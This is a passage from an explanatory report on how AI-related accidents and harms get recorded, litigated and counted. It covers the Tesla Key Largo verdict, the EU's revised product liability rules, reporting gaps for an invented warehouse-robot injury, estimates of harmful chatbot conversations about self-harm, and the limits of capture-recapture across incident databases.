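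Litigation can uncover crash data, as a case against Tesla shows. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car. In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It held Tesla liable for its share of the compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total.

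These percentages are more informative than a single probable cause, but they are a jury's judgment of legal responsibility and do not mean that the software caused a third of the crash. A civil jury also only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not.

Most lawsuits never produce a verdict. FreightWaves reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. A settlement can compensate a family quickly, but it ends discovery, and its terms are often confidential. Even when discovery goes ahead, judges often allow companies to keep sensitive documents from the public. Companies may be especially willing to settle cases where their records would look bad, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a fair sample.

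Many workplace accidents don't reach court. An American worker who qualifies for workers' compensation generally cannot sue the employer but may be able to sue the robot's manufacturer. Few of the 1,076 robot injuries in the Ohio study are likely to have led to discovery, since most were too minor to justify the cost.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make it easier to win compensation without full technical evidence. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Rules from 1985 will continue to cover older products. Under both sets of rules, an injured person must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

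The new directive defines software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot mower, as a download or as an online service. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. While the developer controls updates, it can be liable for a defect that an update introduces or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

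People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. Companies cannot claim, so Hugging Face could not have used these rules to recover its losses from the break-in.

If a robot mower cuts a child's foot and the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, within limits that protect trade secrets. In some situations, the court must also presume part of the case in the family's favor.

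| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| The mower was defective | The manufacturer fails to disclose the records, the mower broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use |
| The defect caused the injury | The family has established the defect, and the injury is typical of it |
| Either of these, or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the family shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

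The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Logs may be its best evidence that the mower worked properly, so it has a good reason to keep them.

The directive also bars courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability on the grounds that a third party contributed to the harm, though they can reduce it if the injured person was partly at fault. In a case like Key Largo, a European court could not reduce what the manufacturer owed the family to account for the driver's 67% share of responsibility, but the manufacturer might be able to recover some of the money from the driver.

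The presumptions can make judgments less useful for studying accidents, because a court could order the mower's manufacturer to pay without establishing whether a vision model missed the foot, a sensor was dirty or a blade guard broke. Analysts can count such a judgment as a confirmed AI failure only if the court also made a finding about the software. EU countries must publish final judgments in these cases from their appeal courts and highest courts, but the first are probably years away, and they will not cover cases that settle.

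## One accident in every system, and what missing reports hide

Suppose a robot carries shelves through a warehouse in Ohio, using a learned vision model to detect people. The model learned mostly from pictures of people standing up, so it fails to detect a worker who is kneeling to pick up a dropped label. The robot keeps driving and breaks the worker's shin. The worker has surgery to repair the bone, spends a night in the hospital and misses six weeks of work.

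In this invented case the AI's error caused the injury. The table shows which systems would record it.

| Record | Would it include the accident? | Likely label | Would it name AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's injury log | Yes, if the employer follows the rules | Fracture | Only if someone mentions it in the narrative |
| Severe injury report to OSHA | Yes, within 24 hours | Hospitalization | Only if someone mentions it in the narrative |
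| National injury survey | Only if the warehouse and the case are in the sample | Fracture, perhaps with a code for a self-driving vehicle | No |
| Ohio compensation claims | Yes, if the worker files a claim and the employer uses the state insurer | Lost-time claim | Perhaps the word "robot" |
| Vehicle crash reports | No, because a warehouse is not a public road | – | – |
| Consumer product and medical device records | No, because the robot is neither | – | – |
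| Press-based databases | Only if a journalist covers it | Robot injures worker | Probably, even without proof |
| State laws on frontier models | No, because they cover only the most advanced models | – | – |
| EU rules, if the warehouse were in the EU | Probably, from August 2028, through the machinery rules | Serious incident | Yes |
| Lawsuit against the robot's maker | Only if the worker sues | Defective product | Possibly, after discovery |

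Up to four official US records could describe this broken leg, and none has a field for the robot's vision model. The supervisor who writes the narrative may not know that the robot had one. The published data do not identify the worker, so anyone who added the four sources together would count the same accident up to four times.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the robot had been moving slowly and only bruised the worker's shin, almost none of these records would exist. An ice pack is first aid, so the employer would not have to log the injury, and the national survey would not count it either. OSHA would receive no report. There might still be a compensation claim if the worker saw a doctor. Yet the model would have made the same mistake, and an engineer could learn as much from it as from the accident that caused the fracture.

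If the same model runs in a household robot that knocks over someone kneeling in a kitchen and breaks the same bone, no employer has to log the injury. The manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it concludes that the robot has a dangerous defect, but the public would normally not see that report. The victim can file a public complaint. The emergency room visit enters the national estimate only if the hospital belongs to the sample, and the AI would appear in the record only if the patient had mentioned it.

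If a driverless car using the same model hit someone kneeling on a public road, the accident would be much better documented. The company must report any collision in which the car strikes a pedestrian within five days and state whether the automated system was on. A federal database would therefore record the automation's involvement even if the pedestrian was only bruised. The broken leg in the warehouse may appear in four sets of records without any mention of the automation.

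Finally, suppose no robot touches the worker, but a program sets a picking rate that wears out the worker's shoulder over several months. The employer may log a strain if it accepts that work was the cause. It would probably not have to file the 24-hour report to OSHA, since there was no single accident. The codes would show overexertion, so a search for "robot" would miss the case.

If all these failures were equally common, a search of official US records for accidents involving AI would find mostly cars.

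### Six stages at which an incident can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six stages. An incident must pass all six to appear, so its chance of appearing is the product of six probabilities, each calculated among the incidents that passed the stage before. They do not estimate these probabilities. The percentages below are invented and applied to 10,000 injuries of each kind.

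| Stage | What has to happen | Robot breaks a bone | Pacing software strains a shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 90%, leaving 9,000 | 60%, leaving 6,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes the AI's part in it | 50%, leaving 4,500 | 10%, leaving 600 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 80%, leaving 3,600 | 50%, leaving 300 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 20%, leaving 720 | 10%, leaving 30 |
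| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50%, leaving 360 | 20%, leaving 6 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 90%, leaving 324 | 50%, leaving 3 |

The two injuries are equally common, but one appears 108 times as often as the other. The percentages differ by no more than a factor of five at any single stage.

Changes over time can mislead in the same way. If a news story taught more workers to connect their strains with the software, attribution might rise from 10% to 30%. The database would then contain nine cases instead of three, even though no more workers had been hurt. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods, but press attention to new technology is rarely stable.

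Even the first stage, noticing a failure, can be hard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), points out that an agent can keep running normally while it produces plausible but wrong answers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those services had engineers watching them, whereas someone who is refused a loan by a faulty model may never suspect that anything went wrong.

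The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people for most of its submissions. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of those contributors seem to submit stories they happen to come across, so they could all easily miss an accident that got two paragraphs in a local paper in Ohio.

Mengesha and colleagues expect the funnel to favor sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who have the means to complain. Their example of a likely entry is a US chatbot's shocking answer that spreads online. Their example of an unlikely one is a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

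### Why companies may avoid keeping records

The robot's manufacturer is most likely to know why the model missed the kneeling worker. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that it also has a reason not to write this down. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies and governments would build similar collections and share them. Eight years later, that has not happened as hoped, and McGregor attributes much of this to liability.

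The argument starts from tort law, under which people who sue over harm that others caused them must establish that the harm occurred. A company that catalogs its AI incidents creates a list of harms, often with a candid account of their causes, and a court can order it to hand the list over. The companies that best understand their failures are therefore the most reluctant to document them. McGregor thinks the problem may get worse as courts apply product liability to software. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

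McGregor's argument is about incentives and does not include an estimate of how many records are missing, but evidence from elsewhere makes it plausible. Wei and Heim cite research on cybersecurity suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation when they fear that plaintiffs will use it against them. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped their customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. This is somewhat more credible because several contributors to their report work for insurers.

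But liability can also encourage record-keeping, because a manufacturer may need its logs to defend itself, especially under the EU's new product liability rules. The effect probably depends on whether a company does worse in court with missing records than with damaging ones.

McGregor notes that many companies already collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. The warehouse accident might be recorded as a ticket about poor detection of people in unusual postures. Engineers could use that ticket to fix the model, but nobody searching the company's files for injuries would find it.

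McGregor advises companies to gather incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could well make products safer, but it would do little to help outsiders count accidents, since a requirement might read "detect kneeling people" without mentioning the broken leg that prompted it.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Officials have decades of experience collecting data on software vulnerabilities, and companies object less because the data do not identify them as the cause of an injury. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incident terms and create a path to federal reporting. A program limited to security would leave out the warehouse accident, because nobody attacked the robot.

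### How reporting works in other industries

High reporting rates are possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that others had filed.

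AI incidents are unlikely to match that reporting rate soon. A bird strike is easy to recognize, often leaves physical evidence and is seldom the pilot's fault. Most witnesses lack the knowledge to recognize that a vision model contributed to a fall or a collision. Having several kinds of reporter would probably help with AI incidents too, because each has only part of the information. In the warehouse, the worker knows what happened, the employer knows the robot's route, and the manufacturer has the software logs.

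Legal duties increase the number of reports from companies. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires it. Duties may also change behavior. When US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole for encrypted data. Complaints are an incomplete measure of harm, so these figures are weaker evidence about the number of victims.

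A vague duty is easier to evade. During investigations into car defects, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and argued that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified. The maker of the warehouse robot could similarly blame the collision on a worker's unusual posture.

Voluntary reporting has a much more mixed record. It succeeded in aviation but attracted few railroads. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would take part as willingly as airlines. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some aviation programs also rely on labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

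Adding more systems creates a different problem if they do not share data. For cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. By contrast, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point and passes each to the right agency. If AI incidents had a similar center, the employer could report the broken leg once and every agency could receive the same case number, so analysts could tell that four records concerned one accident.

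### From 2.4 million harmful conversations to 4 million

Even if every accident were reported, the reports would provide only a count, and calculating a rate also requires knowing how much people were exposed to the risk. Mengesha and colleagues show how analysts can work out a rate when nobody publishes the numbers directly, by estimating how often chatbots encouraged self-harm by US users or failed to discourage it.

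For each month of 2024 and 2025 the team calculated, in effect:

harmful conversations = US weekly users × 0.15% × weeks × share of bad responses

The team used several sources to estimate that weekly chatbot users in the US rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the US. ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of the web traffic to the main chatbots, so the team scaled up ChatGPT's US user numbers to include other chatbots.

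According to OpenAI, 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, there would have been about 51,000 such conversations a week in January 2024. The yearly totals would be about 4 million and 12 million.

The team used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate the share of bad responses, assuming 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. On these assumptions, the number of harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to about 4 million in 2025, but the rate per conversation fell by about 44%.

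This estimate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI published the 0.15% in October 2025, and the team applied it to both years. If people became more willing to discuss suicide with a chatbot over that time, exposure more than tripled. OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is a guess. ChatGPT's share of users was falling, so any difference between it and other chatbots mattered more in 2025. Companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so they may have improved less, or not at all.

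The yearly totals also do not show the decline in late 2025. With the same inputs, the monthly number of harmful conversations would have risen from roughly 130,000 in January 2024 to more than 600,000 in July 2025, then fallen back to roughly 130,000 by December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. A reader who saw only "2.4 million to 4 million" could reasonably conclude that the number was still rising at the end of 2025.

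To express their uncertainty, they gave each harm estimate a 95% range from half to double its value, and each exposure estimate a range from two-thirds to one and a half times its value. They then drew random values from these ranges many times, which gave a 59% probability of more exposure and less harm per use.

This percentage is less informative than it looks. The simulation drew harm and exposure independently, although the team had calculated one from the other. If the estimated number of users is too high, both totals are too high and the rate doesn't change. Some draws would contain more harmful conversations than total conversations. Drawing the two independently therefore probably exaggerates the doubt about the direction of the rate. But the ranges were rough guesses, and they may be too narrow to cover the possibility that other chatbots behaved quite differently from ChatGPT.

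### What the databases showed for the same question

The team also searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor for matching entries.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful conversations per 100 | 60 | 33 | 0.56 |
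| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

The number of raw entries grew sixfold or nearly tenfold, depending on the database, but many entries did not describe a person who had been hurt. Of the 12 in the AI Incident Database for 2025, six were about individuals, three reported safety tests and three summarized a general problem. Most of the OECD monitor's 77 entries were duplicates or general stories, and only three separate cases remained after the team removed them.

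If only individuals are counted, the cases rose from two to six in one database and from one to three in the other. They tripled in both, as did the estimated number of conversations. With so few cases, this could easily be a coincidence, and the two databases probably share some of them, but the counts do not support the falling rate. The estimate also covers bad answers, most of which presumably did not lead to an injury, while the press mostly covers deaths and the lawsuits that follow. Better answers on average might not have prevented the rare long conversations that ended in a suicide.

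### Two other attempts to adjust for use

Driverless car crashes are easier to count because companies must report them. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant reports to the car safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that automated vehicles drove about 57 million miles in the US in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

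The 2025 mileage is a projection from Waymo's announcements and two estimates of its share of all automated driving, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate. A bigger concern is that the regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025. This may explain part of the fall in the rate, and the calculation does not adjust for it.

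Trout and colleagues tried to do the same for frontier AI as a whole. They combined entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on misuse into an index of incidents. They also built an index of usage from the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by a factor of 3.8 and the usage index by a factor of 19, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When they left out one data source at a time, the ratio fell by at least 69% in every case.

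They describe the incident index as a very noisy signal, which is fair because it mixes actual injuries with attempts at misuse that the companies stopped. They also suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, and that alone would make the ratio fall.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, which makes AI look more than ten times safer. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT's daily messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of moderation to messages fell by about 12%. The growth in moderation may also mean that OpenAI looked harder for violations. All three comparisons show a falling rate, but they leave the size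 of any improvement almost completely uncertain.

### Why two news databases can't reveal what both missed

Researchers who study workplace injuries estimate the number of missing cases from the overlap between two lists, a method called capture-recapture. This method would fail on two AI incident databases if both relied on the news.

Imagine 1,000 robot injuries, of which newspapers cover 100. One database finds 60 of those and another finds 50. If they search independently, about 30 cases will be in both. The formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

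60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The estimate equals the number of injuries in the news. The other 900 could not have entered either database, so the overlap contains no information about them. If both databases favor widely reported stories, the overlap might be 40, and the estimate would drop to 75, which is fewer injuries than the newspapers covered.

Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably use many of the same sources, which would push the estimate down. The monitor also has an error that pushes the estimate up. Its software groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news months later can be counted as a second incident. These duplicates lengthen the monitor's list without increasing the number of real matches. The two errors could cancel and produce a believable number by accident.

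A useful second list has to come from people who learn of injuries in some other way. Compensation claims would be a good source for robot injuries, since a worker can file one even if no journalist hears about the injury. An analyst would still have to work out which claims involved AI, and the claim for the broken shin might record only that a robot ran into someone.

Researchers can also use surveys to correct a count. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles complaints. If the same share of victims complained to the FBI, the roughly 42,000 complaints it received about one kind of cryptocurrency fraud in 2024 would imply some 850,000 victims. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and people may report online fraud more or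 less often now. The FBI associates this kind of fraud with AI-generated media, but nobody knows how many of the cases involved such media.

Sometimes missing data cannot be corrected for well enough. Mengesha and colleagues also examined wrongful arrests made after a facial recognition system identified the wrong person. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, who use the technology most. The team concluded that it could not tell whether wrongful arrests per search were rising or falling.
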